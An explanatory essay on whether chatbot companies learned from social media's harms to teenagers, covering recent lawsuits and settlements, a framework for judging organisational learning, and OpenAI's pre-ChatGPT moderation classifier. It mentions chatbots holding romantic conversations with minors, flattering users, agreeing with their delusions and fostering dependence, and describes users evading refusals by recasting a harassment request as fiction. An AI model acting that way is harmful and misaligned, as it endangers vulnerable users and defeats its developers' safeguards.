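# Did the lessons of social media shape how chatbots were deployed?

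## What went wrong on social media, and what lessons were drawn?

A consumer chatbot is a program that the public can talk to, built on a language model. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. Many people use such programs to answer questions or draft letters. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Teenagers began using both kinds while courts, parents and researchers were still arguing over what social media had done to young people. Whether chatbot companies learned from social media's mistakes or repeated them depends on what those mistakes were, and people disagree about that.

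Most social platforms make their money from advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer on them. Their staff track engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent or return visits. They also track retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Designers use A/B tests to see how a change affects these numbers, giving two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they do. For example, a team might show a red badge on the app's icon to one user in a hundred for a fortnight, find that slightly more of them return the following week, and give the badge to everybody. The test doesn't measure whether the extra visits came at two in the morning. After a few thousand such tests, the product will be shaped around whatever holds attention, even if nobody at the company intended to keep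 children awake.

Content moderation consists of rules on what may appear in a product, and the software and people that enforce them. The profession that grew around this work at online platforms is known as trust and safety. Its staff write and enforce rules against abuse, from spam to the grooming of children. They also handle age assurance, meaning any method of finding out whether a user is a child. Asking for a birth date is the cheapest method and the easiest to evade. Checking identity documents works better, but requires every adult to show one.

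### Growth first, rules afterwards

Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Instagram in 2010, and for some years few people outside the companies thought they were dangerous. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who once worked on TikTok's safety teams, recalls that people celebrated social media as a democratic force during the Arab Spring. Vykhrest dates the change in opinion to the mid-to-late 2010s, when several crises came close together, including Russian interference in elections, incitement to violence in Myanmar and Kenya, and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. By 2018 the backlash was known as the techlash.

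Social media companies mostly added rules and staff after scandals. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015, when its service was already spreading fast in Myanmar. In late 2017, while Congress was asking about Russian advertisements, the company promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000. In April 2018, fourteen years after it opened, it first published the detailed rules that its moderators apply. The industry had no formal way to share what it knew about terrorist material until it set up a joint forum, and by then, as Vykhrest points out, Islamic State propaganda had been circulating for years. She also criticizes lawmakers who acted under the pressure of a crisis, and calls Germany's NetzDG, a law against illegal speech online, an excessively blunt tool.

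Protections for children came later still. Instagram's minimum age was 13, but the app did not ask new users for a birth date until December 2019. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. On one slide, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure came from girls' own accounts of how the app affected them, which are weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm. Much of the outrage arose because executives seemed to have known of harms and kept them from the public, according to *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

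Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, shelved a planned Instagram for under-13s. In March 2022 it gave American parents their first supervision tools on Instagram, more than eleven years after the app's launch. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which made under-18s' profiles private by default, restricted who could message them and muted notifications at night. Under-16s needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings. A coalition of states had sued Meta eleven months earlier. The timing fits a company responding to pressure, but it doesn't prove that Meta would otherwise have done nothing.

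### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known at trial as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six. Reports differ on whether she joined Instagram at nine (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026) or eleven (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, making their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

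Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post, which had made cases like Kaley's hard to bring to trial. Her lawyers instead sued over the platforms' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw. They found that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or were likely to be, that the companies failed to warn users adequately, and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Huamani and Ortutay explain that each claim needed nine of twelve votes, and that two jurors consistently disagreed with the other ten.

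Her lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own files. One document included the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to an internal memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's rules barred children that young. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that people were unlikely to keep using a product that gave them a bad experience, which was roughly the assumption the plaintiff disputed. The defence pointed to abuse at home and to therapists who had never recorded social media as a factor in her troubles.

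The verdict is not final. The trial judge declined to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

One day before the Los Angeles decision, a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. That case concerned misleading claims about safety and failures to protect children from predators. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, and Meta said it would appeal.

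### The August settlement

The states' own case against Meta reached a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. In the second week their lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck on government regulation that he had co-written. One slide, quoted in Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he did not remember writing it. Meta settled the next day, 26 August, without admitting wrongdoing.

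The $18 billion headline figure for Meta's settlement combines two agreements, one worth up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and another worth more than $1 billion with Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico and Florida stayed out, Florida because its attorney general thought the terms too soft. Of the $17.1 billion, Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The rest is due only if rival platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. Calvert (2026) reported in early September, in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, that the judge had approved the deal.

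For users under 18, the main changes on Facebook and Instagram, as listed by the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), are these:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, falling to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would widen to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on the same condition
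- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes or reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- an answer within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) also describes compulsory breaks for teenagers who keep scrolling, the first after a quarter of an hour and two more after an hour and an hour and a half. It says the time limits will last five years, or ten if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms. Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish between under-13s, teenagers and adults with a specified level of accuracy.

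Much of this list reverses, by court order, the kind of feature that engagement testing favours, but some of those features remain. Infinite scroll is still allowed, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, and the personalised feed is still the default for teenagers. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but its recommendations do not bind the company and the public will probably never see its reports. In *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine*, the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argues that holding attention is how an advertising business is supposed to work. It estimates that a year's payment equals roughly ten days of Meta's profit.

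Going by the states' published summaries, the terms hardly reach Meta's AI products. The design changes apply to Facebook and Instagram, and neither California's list nor Alabama's includes a rule on what a chatbot may say to a child. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained about this omission in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, telling Gioino (2026) that he had hoped for the direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors that his state had secured in court. Time a teenager spends talking to a Meta chatbot inside Instagram would presumably count towards the two-hour allowance, which would limit the length of the conversation but not its content.

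### Does social media harm teenagers on average?

None of these cases settled the scientific question of whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The best-known argument that it does is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Rates of depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose in several countries from the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives, and Haidt argues that the technology was a major cause. He proposes that it harms teenagers in several ways, including by reducing their sleep, fragmenting their attention and leaving them less time with friends in person. Some of his better evidence comes from a natural experiment, Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that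 students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their campus.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* and rejected its central claim. She wrote that researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had mostly found small, mixed or no effects. In studies that follow the same young people over time, the link may run the other way, with those who are already unwell using the platforms more, or differently. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had earlier examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

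Haidt argues that small correlations can understate the damage from social media. If a whole school moves its social life onto an app, pupils who stay off it suffer too, so comparing users with non-users won't capture the full harm. This is plausible but very hard to test with the data that outsiders have. The National Academies committee concluded in 2024 that the research it had reviewed did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level, though it accepted that particular uses could harm or help particular young people.

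Social media could seriously harm a minority of users even if its average effect is near zero, which is why the National Academies committee wanted platforms to report how much bullying their most bullied users suffer instead of one overall figure. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether negligent design was a substantial factor in one woman's illness, so Meta could lose that case even if Odgers was right about teenagers in general. The states' case did not rest on psychology alone. Calvert sorts the states' claims into deceptive statements about risk, features that induce compulsive use, and the collection of data from under-13s without parental consent. Only the claims about compulsive use come close to the question Haidt and Odgers disagree about.

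The dispute continues partly because the companies hold the data. The National Academies committee said that companies tightly controlled both data and algorithms, and that the process for giving civil society groups access seemed arbitrary and depended on personal connections. In 2021, Facebook took action against researchers who had collected public information on political advertising themselves, for breaking its terms of service.

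### Four lessons that a company can pass or fail

People who lived through this have drawn different lessons from it. Vykhrest offers five: include social as well as technical expertise in safety teams, design for safety from the start, be open about failures, prepare for unintended consequences, and involve the communities at risk. These are sensible, but a company could claim to follow most of them and no one could disprove it. Four narrower statements can be checked against a particular product.

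1. The company protected minors from the day it launched.
2. It did not optimise the product for time spent or return visits.
3. It paid for moderation before the product reached a large scale.
4. It let outsiders check its claims about safety.

The first lesson, drawn from Instagram's eleven years without parental tools, has a drawback that its supporters sometimes overlook. A company cannot treat children differently until it knows which users are children. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gioino that the Meta settlement would subject every user to invasive age checks and would limit what all children can see, whatever their individual needs. The checks can also fail. Some children have fooled software that estimates age from a picture by drawing on facial hair.

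The evidence for the second lesson is more mixed than the slogan suggests. If Odgers is right, a company that maximises time spent may do the average teenager little measurable harm. It is still worth avoiding, because a team that judges every change by return visits will tend not to notice the users for whom returning is the problem. The memo on 11-year-olds suggests how this can happen, since those children counted as a success by the usual measure.

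Myanmar is the clearest case for the third lesson. Neither that lesson nor the fourth depends on the dispute over mental health, and the dispute strengthens the case for the fourth. If independent researchers had been able to study the platforms' own experiments in the 2010s, Haidt and his critics might now disagree about much less.

Some observers are more pessimistic and think companies change only when forced to. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that only adequate regulation and enforcement have ever stopped such firms. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement was a warning to AI developers, who would not get five to seven years to drag out their plans for children and teenagers. On either view, a protection added after a lawsuit is weak evidence that a company learned anything from social media beyond how costly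 lawsuits can be.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Social platforms mostly carry what their users post, and Section 230 developed around that fact. Because a chatbot writes its own content, the company behind it can much less easily argue that someone else wrote the harmful words. Platforms catch many illegal images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known files, but that method is of little use against a sentence a chatbot has just written. However, a chatbot company can train the model that writes the content, a kind of control platforms never had over their users.

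Chatbot conversations are also private. On a public feed, other users can report a post, and journalists or researchers can find it. Nobody else is present when a teenager talks to a chatbot, so outside checking depends even more on what the company chooses to share. Privacy also reduces some of the dangers of social media, because a one-to-one chat has no like counts or classmates to envy, and a stranger cannot use it to reach a child. But the chatbot itself can play a romantic partner, which Instagram's feed never did, and research on feeds and filters offers little evidence about how that affects a 14-year-old.

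Responsibility is also harder to assign. Vykhrest notes that one company may develop a general-purpose model while others build products on it. A small firm can build a flirtatious character on another company's model, and each company can then say the other should have checked the user's age.

Finally, chatbots don't have to depend on advertising. Many are sold by subscription, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a subscriber on a flat fee who chats for six hours a day is less profitable than one who chats for ten minutes. This weakens the motive to maximise time spent, but has much less effect on the motive to maximise return visits, because people cancel subscriptions they have stopped using. Companion chatbots in particular depend on users wanting to come back.

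## How could anyone tell whether a company had learned?

A chatbot company can easily claim on its first day that it has learned from social media. Checking that claim requires a definition of learning that applies to companies rather than people. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of earlier research, defines it as turning conclusions about the past into routines that guide behaviour. These routines include forms, rules and technologies, as well as beliefs that staff take for granted. A routine can outlast everyone who remembers why it exists, so a moderator may follow a rule about posts on suicide without having heard of the case that led to it.

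By this definition, a company has learned only once somebody's work changes, however sincerely an executive regrets what happened on Instagram. At a chatbot company, the change might be a checklist that a team must complete before teenagers get a new feature, or a different metric for choosing which version of a model to release.

Routines also pass between organisations. Regulators and trade associations impose them, professional schools and trade publications teach them, and employees carry them from job to job. Job changes matter a good deal for chatbots, because a company that wanted experienced trust and safety staff in 2022 had to look mostly at online platforms. But growth engineers move too, and they bring the habit of judging every product change by whether users come back. Employing someone who used to work at Facebook is therefore evidence that a company took on some routine from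 social media, but that routine could be either a safety practice or the habit of judging changes by return visits.

It is worth trying to separate learning from compliance, because a company that acts only under an order may well stop when the order lapses. Levitt and March count rules from government agencies as one of the ways experience spreads. But if obeying a regulator is learning, almost any company that loses a lawsuit has learned, and the question becomes too easy.

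### Do companies learn from other companies' failures?

Some of the best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of orbital launches, where it is usually obvious whether an attempt failed. According to strategy+business' summary, *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, and used a regression model to predict each launch's outcome from the organisation's record. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

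In a 2010 University of Colorado Denver news release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, Desai illustrated the finding with two space shuttle flights. Insulation broke off Atlantis during a launch in 2002 and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about it. Insulation broke off Columbia the following January, destroying the shuttle and killing seven people, and investigators recommended 29 changes. To a chatbot company, Instagram's troubles may have looked more like Atlantis than Columbia, because they hadn't stopped anything the company itself was doing.

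These results have a statistical problem. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated artificial records of 1,000 attempts in which the chance of failure was always 1%, so no learning was possible. They then ran a model common in this literature, which predicts failure from running totals of past successes and past failures. On most of these random data sets, it showed statistically significant "learning". One reason is that successes accumulate between failures, and each run of successes ends, by definition, in a failure. The model therefore estimates that past successes raise the chance of failure, and compensates by estimating that past failures lower it.

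Bennett and Snyder applied a safer method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants and found little sign of learning. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die too. They list the rocket study among those that use a similar model, but say the flaw does not necessarily refute such studies. According to Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the committee that gave their paper a prize concluded that, without the remedies Bennett and Snyder suggest, qualitative studies are more informative on this subject than large samples.

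The rocket result also concerns organisations learning from their own failures, whereas a chatbot company would be learning from another company's. The evidence for that kind of learning is thinner. Anne Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories and found that firms sometimes learn from the failures of others, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2000). A study described in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* found that railroads drew mainly on their own experience when results were close to target and turned to other railroads' accidents after disappointing results. ChatGPT's early results did not disappoint OpenAI. If the railroad pattern holds, fast-growing chatbot companies had an unusually weak incentive to study other companies' mistakes.

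Outside monitoring may give companies some of their incentive to learn. *No Firm Is an Island*, a later paper by Madsen and Desai, finds that the rate at which large airlines learned from failures between 1981 and 2011 depended on how strong and active the industry's monitoring bodies were. So outside pressure can lead a company to learn as well as make it act as if it had, which makes the effects of pressure and learning hard to separate.

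### When policy and practice come apart

Even a real change in a company's rules may never reach the product. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look responsible and protects it against claims of negligence. If the rules then get in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep the rules but stop applying them closely, which is called decoupling. It inspects less, lets its goals become vague and drops awkward figures. The paper's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Instagram's age limit fits this pattern, since the app went years without checking users' ages.

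Meyer and Rowan did not consider decoupling fraud, because people inside such organisations often believe in the policy and work hard to make things turn out well despite the gap between policy and practice. An honest head of safety may therefore describe a system that hardly operates, which makes sincerity poor evidence that a policy is working. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to resemble each other on paper and differ in practice, so comparing companies' published safety policies will tend to hide the differences that matter.

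### Testing a cause within a single case

There are too few large chatbot companies for statistics to help much, and nobody can rerun 2022 without the techlash to see what OpenAI would have done. Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars and revolutions, and many of them use process tracing, which tests a causal claim within one case. The researcher works out what each rival explanation implies about the record, then looks for evidence that fits one better than another. Collier (2011) stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* that this depends on careful description of how things stood at particular moments. For a chatbot, that means establishing, for example, what users had to provide to sign up in December 2022 before arguing about why.

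A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true. Suppose a company says that it protected children from launch because of what happened on Instagram. If archived copies of the app show no protections at launch, the claim is false. If they show some, the claim could be true, but the company might have had other reasons for adding them.

Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a claim, but failing one weakens it only modestly. An example would be a pre-launch memo in which a product manager proposes to keep out under-18s and cites Instagram's research on teenage girls. The absence of such a memo means little, because many companies that had learned something would not have written one or would have kept it private. Most evidence is weaker, and process tracers call this weaker kind a "straw in the wind."

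*A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) points out that one can always imagine another cause for a smoking gun, so even this evidence can mislead. Perhaps the product manager cited Instagram because the argument worked on the company's lawyers. In a 2019 addendum, Collier also endorses later work showing that rival explanations need not exclude each other, so a company may have remembered Instagram and also feared a lawsuit.

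### Six checks

These ideas suggest six questions to ask about any safeguard on a chatbot.

1. Does the practice match the lesson? If the lesson is to stop optimising for time spent, a reminder to take a break matches it only loosely, because the team can go on choosing between models by how much people use them. This is a hoop test. A practice that addresses some other problem can't be an application of the lesson, however admirable it is.

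2. Did it come before outside pressure? OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Lawsuits against social platforms shouldn't count as pressure here, because they are part of the experience that a chatbot company was supposed to learn from. A suit against a rival chatbot should. There is some general support for caring about timing. In research on American cities that Levitt and March review, a city's own characteristics explained early adoption of civil service reform better than late adoption, which looked more like imitation.

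3. Did it cost growth or money? Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and so gave up part of its audience. A company that only wants to look responsible has little reason to pay such a price when cheaper gestures are available. But this ban came after lawsuits, so it passes the check on cost and fails the one on timing.

4. Did it survive competition? Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023. In March, after angry complaints, it restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. A safeguard that lasts while users threaten to leave, or while rivals offer something looser, is better evidence than one that is a week old.

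5. Do documents or people link it to social media? In 2022 OpenAI put Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, in charge of trust and safety. That establishes a route by which lessons could have travelled. To show that a particular rule took that route, one would want a document or Willner's own account of where the rule came from.

6. Does it work? OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which are where a troubled user may need them most. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a safeguard operates as described, for instance by posing as a 13-year-old. Whether it leaves teenagers better off is much harder to find out. Hopelab, an organisation concerned with young people's mental health, commissioned a review of all 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescents' use of AI published from 2020 to 2025. Less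 than 15% of this research addressed mental health, and no study examined effects on the developing brain.

### From checks to verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts on a practice. The examples in this table are invented.

| Verdict | What the record shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred | The company used the practice before outside pressure, and there is a documented link to social media experience | An app opens to adults only, and a memo from before launch cites Instagram |
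| Adopted under pressure | The practice exists, but arrived after a lawsuit, regulatory order or public scandal | Parents get supervision tools a month after a lawsuit |
| Claimed but not applied | The company said it followed the lesson, but its recorded conduct shows otherwise | An executive disowns engagement targets while staff receive bonuses for return visits |
| Not attempted | The company neither claimed the lesson nor acted on it | An app never asks users' ages and never mentions children |

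If a practice matches the lesson, the checks on timing and documents mostly determine the verdict. How much the company sacrificed and whether the practice survived competition affect how much confidence the verdict deserves. An early safeguard that required no sacrifice might still count as "transferred", but it would be easier to explain in other ways.

A company can learn and still fail. Levitt and March treat learning as a process, separate from whether its results are good, so an honest early attempt at age assurance can count as "transferred" even if many children get round it. If the company knows the safeguard has failed but keeps advertising it, the case belongs under "claimed but not applied".

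Some practices fit none of the four verdicts. If a company introduced a safeguard early but nothing connects the safeguard with social media, the company may have learned or may have had an unrelated reason, so the verdict should stay open. Verdicts also need dates, since a company could deserve "claimed but not applied" for what it did about teenagers in 2023 and "adopted under pressure" for what it did in 2025.

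### A worked example with invented numbers

Process tracers sometimes express the strength of evidence as a Bayes factor. To compare learning with pressure, one divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the company had learned by its probability if the company was only reacting to pressure:

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{learning})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{pressure})}$$

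The odds that a company had learned, given the evidence, are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this factor. A factor near 1 means the evidence barely changes the odds.

A hypothetical company adds a break reminder to its chatbot after a week of bad headlines. A second launches a companion chatbot before anyone has complained, but admits only adults who prove their age, and so gives up teenage users. All the probabilities below are made up for illustration.

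| Evidence | Probability if the company had learned | Probability if it was reacting to pressure | Bayes factor | Chance of learning, starting from 50% | Chance of learning, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder after bad press | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% | 16% |
| Costly age check before any complaint | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% | 83% |

A company that had learned from social media and one that was only reacting to pressure might both well add a reminder, so a reminder is weak evidence of learning. The age check is unlikely even for a company that had learned, since most would choose something cheaper. But it is twenty times less likely for a company that was only reacting to pressure, because there was hardly any. Someone who gave learning a 20% chance before seeing the age check should now think it probable.

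This result depends on which explanation learning is compared with. The second company might have shut out teenagers because adults are the ones with credit cards. If companies with that motive would adopt such a rule 10% of the time, the Bayes factor for learning over the business explanation is only 2, and an observer who started out 50% confident that the company had learned would end up at 67%. Acting early makes pressure a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out a business model that happens to favour adults. To rule that out, an observer would need to know how much revenue the company gave up.

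Observers may also be tempted to count the same evidence more than once. Bayes factors multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If a company announces five features for teenagers in one blog post after one lawsuit, that is closer to one observation than to five.

A Bayes factor can give a false sense of precision. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher with twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy, nine favouring one theory and three favouring its rival. The researcher rates ordinary observations at 5 to 1 and a secret memo at 50 to 1, which gives a Bayes factor of 156,250 for the first theory. A colleague agrees on which theory each observation favours, but rates the ordinary ones at 1.5 to 1 and the memo at 2 to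 1, and gets a factor of about 15.

They propose instead counting the observations on each side and asking how probable such a split would be if at least half of all the evidence one could have gathered favoured the rival. For nine against three, their formulas give a Bayes factor between about 2.7 and 21, depending on how generously one treats the rival. This result is much harder to inflate. In its simplest form, though, the method gives a break reminder the same weight as a costly age check, and the difference between those two is most of what one wants to know about a chatbot company. It is probably safer to rank the observations by strength than to rely on the numbers assigned to them. People who disagree about whether the age check deserves a factor of 5 or 50 can still agree that it is stronger evidence than the reminder.

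### Where the test can mislead

Outsiders see an unrepresentative sample of a company's records. Internal documents mostly become public through leaks and lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers pick the most damaging ones, while companies publish whatever flatters them. Meta's policy of letting its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children came out through a leak, which Vykhrest treats as itself a failure of transparency. A company that has had no leaks or lawsuits may have no documented link to social media simply because its files are closed, which makes comparisons between companies especially risky. Litigation also affects what people are willing to conclude. Levitt and March observe that conflict over liability makes it harder for organisations to draw clear lessons from rare disasters. Staff who expect a subpoena may also write less down.

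Hindsight is another problem, because people overestimate how probable an event was once it has happened. It is fair to judge a company only by what it could have known when it launched its product. By November 2022, the Haugen documents had been public for a year and Facebook's failures in Myanmar for longer, so OpenAI could have thought about children and moderation. It couldn't have drawn on Haidt's book or the Los Angeles verdict, which came later. Nobody could have predicted from Instagram alone how teenagers would respond to a chatbot playing a boyfriend.

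A company may also learn the wrong thing. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned from experience but are mistaken about what caused what. They think this is more likely when a company is very successful, since almost anything it does will appear to work. A company could conclude from the Haugen leak, for example, that research on harm is risky to keep, and stop doing it. That would be a real lesson from social media, quite possibly adopted before any outside pressure, and only the first check would detect the mistake.

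A subtler mistake would be to copy the platforms' filters, which mostly check one post at a time. Harm from a chatbot can build up over weeks of conversation in which no single message breaks a rule. A company that launched with excellent filters would have learned to pay for moderation early, but it could still miss the conversations that most needed attention.

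## Which content moderation practices carried over to chatbots?

Content moderation was the easiest social media practice for chatbot companies to adopt. By 2022 the platforms had been moderating content for more than fifteen years, and much of their expertise was public or available for hire. OpenAI adopted much of it before releasing ChatGPT, but it didn't begin searching conversations for users in distress until about three years after it had software for catching forbidden text.

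### How chatbot moderation works

To enforce a usage policy against harassment, a chatbot company first trains its model to refuse requests such as one for a message that will frighten a former girlfriend. People write or choose good answers to many sample requests, including polite refusals, and training adjusts the model until it tends to answer the same way. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI described training its models to refuse a wide range of requests that break its policies, which at that time banned erotic content.

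Training gives a model a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so users can sometimes get round it. This user might ask for the same message as dialogue in a novel. A second program, called a classifier, therefore checks both the request and the reply. It scores each text for each forbidden category, perhaps 0.93 for harassment, and the company decides what happens above a given score, such as blocking the reply, showing a warning or saving the exchange for review. A lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless fiction.

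Finally, software or staff review accounts that set off the classifier often or for something serious. They can suspend the user, and in a few kinds of cases they report the user to the authorities.

Facebook and other platforms already used most of these practices in 2015, including written rules, classifiers and account bans. The training step is new, because platforms had no way to train users not to want to post threats. Checking replies is also a change, since the company is moderating its own product's output rather than a customer's post.

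### The classifier OpenAI built before ChatGPT

OpenAI described its moderation classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The paper refers to the moderation systems at YouTube and Reddit and offers its own work as a blueprint for building such systems elsewhere. It also compares the classifier with Perspective API, a Google tool for finding toxic comments online.

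The classifier has five main categories, each with a close counterpart in the rules Facebook published in 2018. The scores below come from a test on public text that OpenAI's labellers had sorted. Each score combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of real violations it catches. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| OpenAI's category | Closest part of Facebook's rules | OpenAI's classifier | Perspective API |
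|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Hateful content | Hate speech | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Violence | Violence and incitement | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Harassment | Bullying and harassment | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-injury | 0.81 | No such category |

The comparison is rough for sexual content and harassment, which the two tools define differently. It also favours OpenAI's tool, because the test used OpenAI's definitions. On comments that Google's team had labelled, Perspective did better, scoring 0.75 for threats while OpenAI's tool scored 0.61.

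Three further scores cover the worst material: sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence. The definitions allow sex education and quoting a hateful remark to discuss it. Platform rules drew similar distinctions. But neither OpenAI's categories nor Facebook's rules covered a program that flatters its users, agrees with their delusions or encourages them to depend on it. Platforms had little reason to write such a rule, because the posts they moderated came from people.

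Building the classifier was difficult mainly because violations are rare. Only 0.04% of the sampled prompts involved self-harm, so someone would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one. The team therefore had the current version of the classifier score a large batch of real traffic. It then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these texts, and the team trained a new version on the results. In one experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way broke some rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

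The labels needed checking too. The team held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions when outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed. The overall rate of agreement was a poor measure of the labels' quality, because a labeller who missed every violation would still agree with the auditor about nearly all the harmless texts. So for each category, auditors rechecked ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had rated as likely violations.

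Moderation methods carried over from social media better than the data did. Public collections of abusive text come largely from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, and their entries are much shorter than what people typed into OpenAI's models. An early version of OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", apparently because so many of its hateful examples were tweets. A version trained only on public text scored 0.06 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding artificial examples and 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised this to 0.62.

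The main weakness Markov and colleagues acknowledge is their classifier's limited coverage of languages other than English, a problem Facebook had already had in Myanmar. Only about 5% of their training examples were non-English, and they had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. They explain that nearly all their traffic was in English, which was reasonable for a tool used mostly by software developers but less reasonable once OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public around the world.

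Even so, the classifier should be rated "transferred". It fits the lesson about paying for moderation before a product reaches a large scale, it came before any scandal over ChatGPT, and its designers name the platforms whose systems they had in mind. But there were also strong business reasons to build it. Markov and colleagues mention customers who want to reduce the risk to their brands, and a model that produces racist remarks is hard to sell. A company that knew nothing about what happened in Myanmar might therefore have built much the same classifier.

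### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

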